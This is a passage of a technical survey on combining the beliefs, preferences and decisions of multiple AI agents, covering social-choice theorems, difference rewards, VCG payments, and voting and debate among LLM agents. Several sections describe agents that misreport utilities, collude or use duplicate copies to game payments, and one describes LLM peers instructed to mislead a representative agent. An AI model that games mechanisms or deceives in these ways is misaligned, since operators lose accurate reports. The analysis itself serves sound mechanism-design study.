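| Total | | −0.2 | −0.2 | |

Both agents want the plan, so the Pareto condition requires the group to adopt it, even though together they are certain to lose 0.2. They agree on the plan only because they have different beliefs about demand and want opposite things from it.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind does not bind the group, because a shared preference is compelling only if the agents also share the reasons for it. Each agent can reason well from its own forecast, and the problem comes from how forecasts and interests are distributed among the agents.

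Agents can agree on a decision procedure for incompatible reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which some voters want to approve an amendment, others want to reject it, and each side believes it has the support of more than two-thirds of the voters. Everyone supports a two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it.

Mongin had already shown in 1995 that the conflict is general. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) summarises the theorem for agents and a group that all maximise expected utility, each with its own probabilities. The Pareto condition then forces the group to copy one agent's preferences, unless the agents all share the same beliefs or the same utility function.

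Two private purchases show why. Agent 1 can pay 0.8 for reserve power that is worth 1 to it in a surge and nothing otherwise. It expects to gain 0.1, and agent 2 is unaffected, so the group must approve. If agent 1's utility has any weight, the group must therefore put the chance of a surge above 0.8. Agent 2 can pay 0.8 for something worth 1 to it only if there is no surge. By the same reasoning, the group must put the chance of a surge below 0.2. The group cannot do both, so one agent must have a weight of zero.

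Letting the agents hold a range of beliefs about the probabilities may not remove the impossibility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) builds on a model in which each agent prefers an option only if it does better under every belief in the agent's range. In that model, the group can give everyone weight if the ranges overlap, as 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.6 do. Nakamura lets agents treat some beliefs in the range as more plausible than others, and finds that the group then has to ignore someone unless there is a belief that every agent considers most plausible. The impossibility returns even if one agent's best estimate is 0.40 and the other's is 0.41, and two independently built forecasting programs will hardly ever have exactly the same best estimate.

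### Ways to combine beliefs

Most proposed solutions weaken the Pareto condition so that it no longer applies to cases like the rerouting plan. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply it only to choices where all the agents assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. The group's utilities and probabilities are then each a linear combination of the agents' own. The condition doesn't cover the rerouting plan, so the group can reject it.

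Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep more of the original condition. They count unanimity only if some single belief would justify the choice for every agent. Agent 1 gains from the rerouting plan only if the chance of a surge is above 0.55, and agent 2 only if it is below 0.45. No single probability satisfies both, so the plan fails. The test is convenient for an arbiter, who doesn't have to decide whose forecast is right.

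A group can also keep the full Pareto condition and give up having a single belief. Brandl describes a rule by Yves Sprumont that rescales the expected utilities each agent calculates and then adds them up. With the numbers in the table, a plain sum of the agents' expected utilities scores the plan at +1.4, so the group would adopt a plan that is certain to produce a loss. That may be acceptable when two owners are betting with their own money, but it is a poor way to run equipment that one company pays for.

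Brandl's own rule, belief-averaged relative utilitarianism, has three steps:

1. Average the agents' probabilities.
2. Rescale each agent's utility to run from 0 to 1, and add the results.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected total under the averaged probabilities.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition allows an agent's weight to depend on everyone's preferences. Brandl adds conditions that fix the weights. The most important one extends the restricted Pareto idea to an agent that is indifferent to everything. If the group is tied between two options and such an agent comes to prefer one of them, the group should prefer it too, provided that the agent and the group assign the same probabilities to the results. Another condition prevents changes in the agents' preferences over redundant options from affecting the choice among the rest. Brandl also requires that no agent can impose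 its belief on the group and that the rule treat all agents alike.

Without equal treatment, each agent has two fixed weights, one for its beliefs and one for its utility. I expect engineers to find this version more useful, because an operator can give more weight to the beliefs of the agent with the better forecasting record without giving more weight to its interests. If agent 1's forecast counts three times as much as agent 2's, the group's probability of a surge is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

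Rescaling remains a weakness because the result depends on which outcomes are listed. In the radio cell, for example, a faulty setting changed the choice. Brandl accepts that the rule loses its appeal when the set of outcomes changes from one decision to the next.

Averaging probabilities can also discard information, as in this example adapted from Brandl's horse race. A fault is equally likely to be on any of three power lines, and a crew has time to check either lines 1 and 2 or line 3, which is longer. Agent 1's sensor then rules out line 1, and agent 2's rules out line 2. Each agent now puts the chance that the fault is on line 3 at one half, so each is indifferent between the two jobs. Averaging their probabilities gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for the three lines, so the group is also indifferent. But the two readings together prove that the fault is on line 3.

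A rule by Franz Dietrich multiplies the agents' probabilities and rescales them, which gives the right answer here. However, one agent can eliminate the true explanation by wrongly assigning it a probability of zero. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that a planner who knows enough about the agents' beliefs to apply the restricted Pareto condition already knows enough to pool this kind of private information. A team should therefore exchange its readings first and average only the disagreement that remains.

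### Rankings without numbers

Agents may only be able to rank their options. Suppose three regions are waiting for power, and a hospital agent, a water agent and a transport agent each rank the regions.

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | North | East | South |
| Water | East | South | North |
| Transport | South | North | East |

Two of the three agents prefer North to East, two prefer East to South, and two prefer South to North. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Whichever region the crew starts with, a majority of the agents would prefer another. If the controller compares the regions in turn, the order decides the result. If it compares North with East first and then the winner with South, it selects South. If it compares East with South first and then the winner with North, it selects North.

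Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting method does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy together when there are more than two options:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
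- If every agent prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single agent's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.

The same three rankings show roughly why. Suppose the hospital and water agents can together always get their way. Both prefer East to South, so the group does too. If the group also prefers East to North, the water agent has prevailed against both of the others. If it doesn't, it must rank North above South, and the hospital agent has prevailed against both of the others. By the last condition in the list, whichever agent prevailed would win the same comparison wherever the third region stood in the rankings. Combined with the Pareto condition, this extends that agent's power to every pair of options. In larger groups, the same step shows that any all-powerful subset of two or more agents contains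 a smaller all-powerful subset. The Pareto condition makes the whole group all-powerful, so repeating the step leads to a single agent that always prevails.

### Ways around Arrow's theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen took the theorem to show that rankings contain too little information. Suppose the three agents can estimate how much restoring each region first would save, in thousands of euros.

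| Agent | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Transport | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 8 |

The rankings are the same as before, but North now wins. The common currency is essential, because the impossibility remains if the numbers cannot be compared between agents, as Sen also proved.

Grades require less than numerical utilities do. Each agent could grade the effect of a delay on each region as tolerable, serious or critical, and the group could rank the regions by their median grade. With an odd number of agents, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. The agents must use the grades in the same way, because an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies if their thresholds can differ widely. Service contracts could largely ensure this by defining each grade in minutes or megawatts.

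Restricting the possible preferences works well when the options lie along a line. Preferences are single-peaked if each agent has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such agents, majority votes never produce a cycle, and the winner is the middle agent's favourite. If the number of agents is even, the designer can add a "phantom" voter with fixed preferences, for example one that favours the operator's default setting. Transmission power suits this method because it is a single setting that ranges from low to high. In the radio cell the favourites are High, High and Low, so the middle one is High. The possible orders for restoring regions do not fall naturally along a line, and the method does not generally extend to choosing several settings at once.

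Weakening Arrow's other conditions tends to have greater drawbacks. If the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, the only remaining rules let a fixed set of agents decide whenever its members agree and give each member a veto. A consortium might accept such a rule despite the vetoes.

Dropping the condition that irrelevant options must not matter allows the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. The *Arrow's Theorem* entry gives an example with four options and three voters, in which B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the voter who ranks A first moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem deals with such opportunities for misreporting.

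### One owner or several

An owner that controls all the agents can satisfy many of these conditions by design.

| Requirement | One owner | Several owners |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The owner can program it into every agent | Each owner decides for its own agents |
| Shared probabilities | All the agents can use the same forecast | Owners may keep data private or trust different models |
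| Comparable utilities | The owner sets the exchange rates | Owners have to negotiate them, and each may gain by overstating its needs |
| Known range of preferences | The owner can check the agents' functions in advance | Any owner can replace its agent |
| No dictator | The owner can waive it | Usually a condition of taking part |

For a single owner, Arrow's theorem is mostly a reason to keep the information that rankings leave out. The owner can adopt a priority rule that lets an emergency agent make the final decision, or put a price on delay and add up the costs. Checking agents' preferences in advance still takes work, because their rankings can change with the state of the network. It is harder with LLM agents, which may give different recommendations in the same situation.

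Several owners can meet some of the conditions by contract, for instance by paying for a joint forecast or agreeing on a table of outage costs. But they cannot remove each owner's option to leave. In the discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a commenter imagines two agents that each want at least 90% of a resource and get nothing from a smaller share. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Neither would agree to let the other have the resource for certain, but both would gain from a coin flip. A group that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the coin flip to both of its possible outcomes, so requiring that an agreement leave nobody worse off than they would be without one conflicts with Harsanyi's conditions.

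Another participant suggests flipping the coin first and then building a group utility function that favours the winner. The commenter objects that the agents have then made the hard choice themselves, and the function does not represent what they jointly want. Operators that share a mast can usually take turns instead, but they need to write the turns into their contract, because a weighted sum of their utilities may be the same whether they take turns or the mast always serves the same operator.

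## Giving each agent a goal that serves the group

Each agent acts on its private utility, so a good group utility function is not enough. In the radio cell, an energy agent that counts only energy will keep pushing for Low even though High has the highest summed utility. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, distinguish two cases. A designer who owns all the agents can write their private utilities, but if the agents already have their own goals, the designer can only add incentives, such as payments.

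### How much weight to give the group

A single owner could give every agent the group's utility, or let each agent look after its own speciality, or mix the two. A simple mix is

(1 − w) × own utility + w × total utility of the other agents.

The agent is selfish at w = 0, ranks the options exactly as the sum does at w = 0.5, and is selfless at w = 1. In the radio cell, the energy agent switches from Low to High once w passes 3/7 (about 0.43), and all three agents then want High until w reaches 0.6. At w = 1, the latency agent proposes Low, the throughput agent Medium and the energy agent High, because each ignores the interest it was built to look after.

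Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, found a similar weakness when they simulated firefighting. Six agents each protected one region of a park with one, two or three bulldozers, which they could lend to one another. Hogg and Jennings compared five weightings, from selfish to selfless, and measured the land lost to fire, averaged over 12 runs with two to six fires each.

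Agents with equal weights lost the least land across the whole park. This is expected, because each one maximises its own estimate of the total that the experimenters measured. The selfless agents did worse because they never asked for help, even when a neighbour had idle bulldozers. The selfish agents did even worse because they wasted time asking for bulldozers that other selfish agents would not lend.

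Adding a few selfish agents to a selfless group helped, because someone then used the idle bulldozers, but adding more reversed the gain. Groups with equal weights declined more steadily as the share of selfish agents grew, since their members refused to lend bulldozers when doing so would hurt them too much. Hogg and Jennings also built agents that adjusted their weights, and the number of neighbours they considered, according to the state of the fire and the bulldozers available. In some conditions this reduced an agent's losses by almost half. Part of the gain came from doing less computation, since calculating every other agent's utility takes time. Hogg and Jennings considered that calculation practical for tens of agents but not for thousands.

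In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (2003), Glass and Grosz studied whether agents should keep their promises to a team when better-paid work turns up. Twelve simulated agents maintained a computer system for 52 weeks, with 400 team tasks and 250 to 350 outside offers a week. The offers paid more on average, but accepting one meant dropping a team task. The team shared the cost of the dropped task, and the agent that dropped it received less valuable tasks later.

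Each agent also kept a private score of its loyalty. Turning down an offer worth 60 to do a task worth 20 added 60/20 = 3 points, and accepting the offer subtracted 20²/60, or about 6.7. Glass and Grosz varied the weight of this score relative to expected income and averaged the results of 30 runs.

Giving loyalty more weight always raised the team's income from its own tasks. With ten tasks in each time slot, total income, which included the outside jobs, peaked at a weight of about 0.3, though the difference from neighbouring weights was within the margin of error. With two or six tasks per slot, total income was highest when loyalty had no weight and changed little over a wide range of weights above zero. The 0.3 figure therefore can't be assumed to suit other systems.

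The loyalty score measured promises kept, not total income. Agents that weighted the score heavily refused jobs that would have earned more than enough to make up for the harm to the team. An owner who cares about total income should therefore put total income itself into the private utility, rather than a stand-in for it.

Agents that knew the date the team would break up dropped nearly three times as many tasks in the last week as agents without a known end date. In mixed groups, the less loyal agents earned slightly more than their loyal colleagues, although everybody earned less in a group where all were disloyal.

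### Crediting an agent with the difference it makes

In a large group, almost everything that happens to the group's utility is the work of other agents. The difference reward removes most of that. It is the group's utility minus what it would have been without this agent's action:

Dᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a without agent i's action).

Suppose nine jobs, each with its own agent, choose between a large server that can finish six jobs and a small one that can finish two. The group's utility is the number of jobs finished. If all nine choose the large server, six finish. Six would also finish if any one agent were absent, so each agent's difference reward is 6 − 6 = 0. An agent that moves to the small server raises the total to seven and receives a reward of 7 − 6 = 1.

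Now suppose two agents move at the same time and eight jobs finish. If every agent receives the group's utility as its reward, all nine rewards rise from 6 to 8, even for the seven agents that did nothing, and a learning program may come to treat staying put as a good decision. With difference rewards, the two agents that moved earn 1 each and the others earn 0.

Selfish agents would also spread out in this example, because a job on the less crowded server is more likely to finish. But they make choices that are bad for the group when overloading a server reduces the number of jobs it finishes. Suppose each job above a server's capacity reduces that number by one. The best plan is then to run six jobs on the large server and two on the small one while the ninth waits. A selfish agent with the ninth job would join the large server instead, because its job would have a 5/7 chance of finishing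 there, even though the total would fall from eight to seven. Its difference reward is −1 for joining and 0 for waiting.

The difference reward does not determine which agent should move. All nine agents on the large server have the same reason to leave it, and if they all leave together, the small server finishes at most two jobs. The agents have to take turns or add some randomness to their choices.

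Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, set out two properties that a private utility should have. It should be aligned, meaning that when one agent alone changes its action, its private utility rises exactly when the group's utility does. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends strongly on the agent's own actions and weakly on everyone else's. The group's utility is aligned but hard to learn from in a large group. The difference reward is also aligned, because agent i can't affect the subtracted term, and it is easier to learn from because the subtraction cancels much of the noise from other agents.

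They tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar unless it is full. Each week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest when x is 6. They ran each method 50 times.

| Private utility | Group reward, typical run at week 2,000 | Weeks until the group settled at the best result |
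|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 |
| Group's utility | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Equal share of the night's value | 3.25 | Never |

With 168 agents, the best arrangement puts six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Under equal shares, an agent in the crowd receives almost nothing, but would receive e^(−7/6), or 0.31, by joining a six-visitor night. Every agent has the same incentive, so they spread out until about 24 attend each night and the group's utility falls to roughly 3. Under the difference reward, an agent would receive about −0.03 for joining a six-visitor night, so it stays in the crowd. Equal shares add up to the group's utility, so dividing a total among the agents doesn't guarantee that they will increase it.

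The best result also leaves 132 of the 168 agents with a worthless evening. That may not matter if they are all programs with one owner. If they represent customers, the group utility function needs to account for how benefits are distributed among them, because agents given a difference reward will pursue whatever function the designer chose.

### Difference rewards in larger groups

In *Designing Agent Utilities for Coordinated, Scalable and Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Tumer used up to 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to switch on one inaccurate measuring device. The aim was for the errors of the active devices to cancel out. Each result is an average of 1,000 runs.

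How much an agent could learn depended heavily on how Tumer defined the outcome "without" it. One version removed the agent's device. An agent that left its device off then always earned 0, whether or not that was the right decision, so it learned nothing from about half its experience. Another version subtracted the average result of the agent's two possible actions. On the crowded server, that would give a job −0.5 for staying and +0.5 for moving, so the agent learns from either choice.

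With 1,000 agents, the averaging version's error was about 20 times smaller than that of a central search and more than 600 times smaller than that of agents trained on the group's utility. The version that removed the device did worse than the central search. In groups of 50 and 100, the averaging version still beat the search after half the agents failed midway. But the central search was basic and randomly changed a quarter of the choices at each of 200 steps. A good central optimiser might have done much better.

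An agent also has to know enough about the others to calculate its difference reward. In the bar problem it needed only the attendance on its own night. In *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, Tumer and Adrian Agogino gave 100 agents a similar problem but let each of them see only some of the others. In one method, each agent received the true group utility by broadcast and subtracted a term based only on the agents it could see. This worked worse when agents could see half the group than when they could see a twentieth, because an agent that sees half the group subtracts a large number that is wrong, while one that sees almost nobody subtracts almost nothing and learns from the group's utility. At most levels of communication, agents did better when they estimated what the hidden agents were doing and used the same estimate in both parts of the formula, so that the errors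 largely cancelled.

Researchers now use the same idea to train LLM agents. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. A "Thinker" wrote out reasoning and a "Solver" used it to produce the answer. The Thinker's reward was the pair's result minus the result when the Solver worked alone. The Solver needed a different reward, because removing the Solver would leave no answer.

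On MATH500, a standard problem set, the difference reward beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main comparison. On the smaller AMC23 test, three models gained 10 to 15 points and one lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with the difference reward and 87.0% with the shared reward. The difference reward also used more computation, so these results are only modest evidence for it.

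LLM agents make it harder to estimate what would have happened without one of them. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each report on one region of an image and another agent combines their reports. Deleting one regional report gives the combining agent an unfamiliar kind of input, so the change in the result depends partly on how well that agent handles the missing report. Estimating the effect of individual messages also takes more computation as the number of messages and the length of the record grow, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

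### When the true goal gives a worse result

Even perfectly aligned agents can settle on a poor outcome that none of them can improve alone. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its private utility by changing only its own action. The price of anarchy for a class of problems is the lowest ratio, across those problems, of the group's utility at the worst equilibrium to the best utility attainable. The ideal value is 1, and some papers use the inverse ratio. In the server example where crowding does damage, selfish agents finish seven jobs instead of eight, so the ratio in that case is 7/8.

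Suppose two drones inspect a power grid. Drone 1 can visit substation A or substation B, each worth 1. Drone 2 can visit A or a fence worth nothing. A second visit to the same place adds no value. The best plan sends drone 1 to B and drone 2 to A, for a total of 2. But if drone 1 starts at A and drone 2 at the fence, the total is 1 and neither drone can raise it alone, because drone 1 would only swap one substation for another and drone 2 would only repeat drone 1's inspection.

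The ratio here is 1/2. This is a covering problem, meaning that a place contributes its full value as soon as one agent covers it. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1/2 is the worst possible ratio for covering problems when every agent maximises the true group utility.

The designer can get a better result by giving the drones a false measure, in which a second visit adds half the value of the place. Drone 2 now moves to A and raises the false total to 1.5. That gives drone 1 a reason to move to B, and both totals reach 2. A suitable false measure raises the guarantee for 20 agents from 0.5 to about 0.632. As the number of agents grows, the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, which is also about 0.632. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) gives this limit as the best possible. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource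 Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to calculate the best measure for a wide range of resource allocation problems with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation.

The false measure can also lead agents away from the best plan. Suppose each drone can visit either A, worth 1, or a cable, worth 0.4. The best plan sends one drone to each, for a total of 1.4, and under the true utility neither drone would switch. Under the false measure, the drone at the cable would move to A for a credit of 0.5, and the true total would fall to 1. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) proves that this conflict is general. A design with the best possible guarantee for the worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than 1 − 1/e of the optimal total for the best one. An operator that can steer its agents towards good equilibria may therefore do better with the true utility.

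Letting agents decide in groups is another remedy. If the two drones could change places together, they would go straight to the best plan. In Ferguson and colleagues' covering problems with 20 agents, the guarantee rises from 1/2 when each agent decides alone to 1 when all 20 decide together. However, larger groups need more computation. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023), a longer study by the same researchers, finds that the number of comparisons grows exponentially with group size.

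All these guarantees depend on what the agents know about each other. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) studies compromised agents in covering problems where each agent's private utility is its marginal contribution, the value that it adds. With K compromised agents the guarantee is 1/(1 + K), so with three it is a quarter. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) looks for the best private utilities when each agent sees only part of the group. It proves that, for covering problems, the marginal contribution is best on many kinds of communication networks. The case for a private utility that differs from the marginal contribution is therefore strongest when agents are well informed about one another.

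### False reports

When the agents have several owners, the designer doesn't write the private utilities and may not know them, so the designer has to ask for them. In the radio cell, the energy agent's true utilities for High, Medium and Low are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and High has the largest total and is chosen. If the agent reports 0, 0 and 1 instead, the totals become 1.9, 1.5 and 2.1, and Low is chosen. The lie raises the energy agent's real utility from 0.1 to 0.7 and lowers the real total from 2.0 to 1.8.

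The other agents can retaliate. If each reports 1 for its favourite and 0 for everything else, High gets 2, Low gets 1 and Medium gets 0. The sum then only counts favourites and no longer reflects how much each agent cares. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If an agent learns from rewards and gets better results when its reports are higher, training will push its reports up.

Changing the rule does not solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, concerns rules that pick one winner from the agents' rankings. If at least three options can win and the agents may have any ranking, then either one agent always gets its favourite, or some agent can sometimes do better by misreporting. Gibbard also proved a version that covers other kinds of reports, including numbers, as long as the procedure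 does not involve chance. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, limits how well a rule can combine rankings even when they are honest.

The theorem doesn't apply to every decision. Agents have no reason to lie in a majority vote between two options, or when preferences are single-peaked and the group chooses the middle agent's favourite. In the radio cell the energy agent already has the lowest favourite, so no false report from it can lower the middle one. The theorem also leaves open how often a lie would help an agent, and whether the agent would know enough about the others to find such a lie. An operator can also check some reports. An energy agent that reports kilowatt-hours has less room to exaggerate than one that reports a utility, because the operator can read the meter.

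### Making agents pay for their effect on others

Payments offer another way out. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism takes its name from three economists. It chooses the option with the highest reported total, then charges each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others. That is the best total the others could have had without the agent, minus the total they get with it. Honest reports in the radio cell lead to High and these payments:

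| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total at High | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 1.3, at Low | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Throughput | 1.3, at Medium | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 1.9, at High | 1.9 | 0 |

The energy agent pays nothing because the others would have chosen High anyway. If it reports 0, 0 and 1, the setting changes to Low, where the others get 1.1 instead of 1.9. It then owes 0.8 for a change worth 0.6 to it, so lying leaves it 0.2 worse off.

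Truthful reporting is each agent's best strategy, whatever the others report. An agent's utility minus its payment equals its true utility plus the others' reported total, minus a number that it cannot influence. The agent therefore does best when the mechanism maximises the sum of its true utility and the others' reported total, which the mechanism does if the agent reports truthfully. The difference reward follows the same logic, applied here to agents with goals of their own. Tumer and Agogino point out the resemblance.

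The argument assumes that utility can be measured in money, so that a payment of 0.3 lowers the latency agent's utility by exactly 0.3 and a unit means the same for every agent. That is plausible for companies that can express delays and energy in euros. It is less plausible for a public hospital on a fixed budget, which may need the network badly but be unable to pay. A software agent will also ignore payments unless its owner has included them in its private utility. The mechanism makes agents honest when the group maximizes a sum of utilities, weighted or unweighted, but the same payments do not generally do so under the Nash product or the max-min rule.

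Agents can also collude. If the latency and throughput agents each add 0.5 to their reports for High, the setting stays the same but neither pays anything, because each one's inflated report is enough for High to win without the other. A single owner can get a similar result with duplicate agents. If the energy agent's vendor installs a second copy and both report 0, 0 and 1, Low wins with 3.1. With one copy removed, Low would still win with 2.1 against 1.9 for High, so neither copy changes the outcome alone and both pay nothing. An operator that uses these payments has to know who owns each agent.

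The last difficulty is that the payments, which total 0.5 when agents in the radio cell report honestly, have to leave the group. Refunds that depend on an agent's own report can bring back the incentive to lie. If a consortium returned the money in equal shares, the energy agent could raise its report for Low from 0.7 to 0.85. High would still win, but the other two agents' payments would rise to 0.45 and 0.25, and the energy agent's refund would grow from about 0.17 to 0.23.

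In other cases the organiser has to pay the agents, for example when battery owners bear a cost each time they help the grid. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies how to set these payments when only the agents know their own costs and the total must stay within a budget whichever agents take part. A natural payment rule is the Shapley value, which pays each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have joined. *Compensation Design* shows that this rule may leave no pure Nash equilibrium. In that case, whichever agents take part, at least one would rather change its decision to join or stay out.

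## Deciding by vote, negotiation or consensus

Agents with suitable private utilities still have to choose one joint action. When no central program compares the options, they can vote, discuss the matter, elect a leader, bargain, or run a protocol that makes them all adopt the same value.

| Procedure | What each agent needs | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Its own judgement or ranking | One ballot per agent | Shared errors, cycles, strategic ballots |
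| Discussion | The other agents' answers and reasons | Several rounds in which everyone reads everyone | Agents adopt a confident wrong answer |
| Elected leader | The candidates' plans | An election, then the leader's instructions | A bad leader, or one that stops working |
| Negotiation | Its own needs and the other side's offers | Several rounds of offers | No deal, or a poor one close to the first offer |
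| Byzantine agreement | A limit on how many agents may be faulty | Rounds that increase with that limit | Agents stall, or agree on a bad value |

With ten agents, a vote takes ten messages if one component counts the ballots, while a discussion in which each agent writes to all the others takes 90 messages a round.

### Pooling evidence and weighing interests

Suppose three agents each judge which of two power lines has a fault, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because the vote fails only when at least two agents are wrong. If all three rely on the same sensor and always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

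A vote also ignores how sure each agent is. Suppose two agents put the chance that the fault is on line A rather than line B at 55%, and the third, which has a better sensor, puts it at 5%. Line A wins by two votes to one. But if the two lines were equally likely at the start and the agents' evidence is independent, multiplying their odds gives line A a chance of only about 7%.

*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither voting nor debate can do better on average than an ideal decision-maker with all the agents' evidence, because each procedure uses a reduced version of that evidence. In the paper's tests, a method that multiplies the agents' estimated probabilities beat voting and debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Multiplying is exact only when the agents' evidence is independent. Language models trained on much the same text have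 overlapping knowledge, so the product is overconfident and adding another similar model helps little.

This reasoning doesn't apply to conflicts of interest. When the latency agent prefers High power and the energy agent prefers Low, neither is mistaken, so more votes don't bring the group closer to a correct answer. A second latency agent with its own sensor would add evidence to a vote about a fault, but it would only give latency more weight in a vote about power.

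Many infrastructure decisions combine a question that has a right answer with a conflict of interest. For example, agents should pool their evidence to estimate how much electricity a district will need tonight. If there isn't enough, deciding whose supply to cut involves a conflict of interest, so the operator has to choose an aggregation rule for that decision.

*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a vote that pools judgements about a working search engine. GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 receive the same information and vote separately on which idea to try next and whether to keep or undo a code change. When they disagree about the direction, which happens in a small fraction of cases, a human scientist reads their reasons and decides. A single model handles less important work. The three votes count equally, which makes sense only while the models are about equally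 good.

### Discussion before a decision

Agents that talk before deciding can correct one another's errors, but they can also spread them. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared discussions among Llama 3 models that ended by consensus, where the agents talked until they agreed, with discussions that ended by a vote or by the decision of one agent acting as judge. Consensus worked better on knowledge questions, while voting and a judge worked better on logic questions. Groups did better when each agent first wrote its own answer, and long discussions made the results worse.

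On the legal questions in *L-MAD* (2026), models with at least 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) generally did better when they had to reach agreement. Models with 8 billion did better when they voted, because in discussion they tended to adopt the first or dominant argument even when it was wrong. An operator with small models therefore has reason to collect their answers separately.

Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, even among different models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and in 23.9% of those they ended up all agreeing on a wrong answer.

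Wang and colleagues added a step to determine whether the system acts on the result or passes it to a person. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages them. It uses earlier questions with known answers to set a cut-off low enough that the right answer passes in about 95% of cases. If only one answer to a new question passes, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

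At the end of the debate, this step flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers for human review, along with 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A much simpler rule, which acts on the leading answer only if its average probability is at least 95%, flagged 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The more elaborate method also offers a statistical guarantee and gives the reviewer a short list of plausible answers. Both advantages depend on having past cases that resemble the new one, which an operator may have for routine faults but probably not for a rare blackout. The method can also leave people with most of the decisions, as it did in law, where it referred about 94% of the questions to them.

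Some systems ask one agent to consult the others and then decide on the user's behalf. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such a representative agent gives way to its peers. The agent received answers and reasons from five others, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. When all five peers argued for a wrong answer, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

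A single misleading peer did more damage when it wrote a longer argument, and groups of misleading peers did more damage when they used a more capable model. The main tests used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was misled about as easily.

Following the majority is sensible when the other agents are honest and have independent evidence. The representative agent's peers were not honest and had no independent evidence, but it had no reliable way to tell. If it recorded its own answer before reading theirs, an operator could at least see when the group had led it to change that answer.

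### Electing a leader

A group can also let one member lead. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) tests this in AgentElect, a simulation in which LLM agents harvest a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. In each of up to six cycles, every agent privately decides how much to take. The remaining stock then multiplies by a random factor between one and three, up to the lake's capacity of 100 units. The simulation ends if the stock falls below about five units. With a full lake and the average growth factor of two, eight agents can each take 6.25 units per cycle and the stock will grow back to 100.

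In the groups with elections, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive each proposed a policy. The other agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes became leader for that cycle. The leader's policy was advisory. After the harvest, only the leader saw how much each agent had taken. It reported to the group, truthfully or not, and opened a discussion of up to 50 messages.

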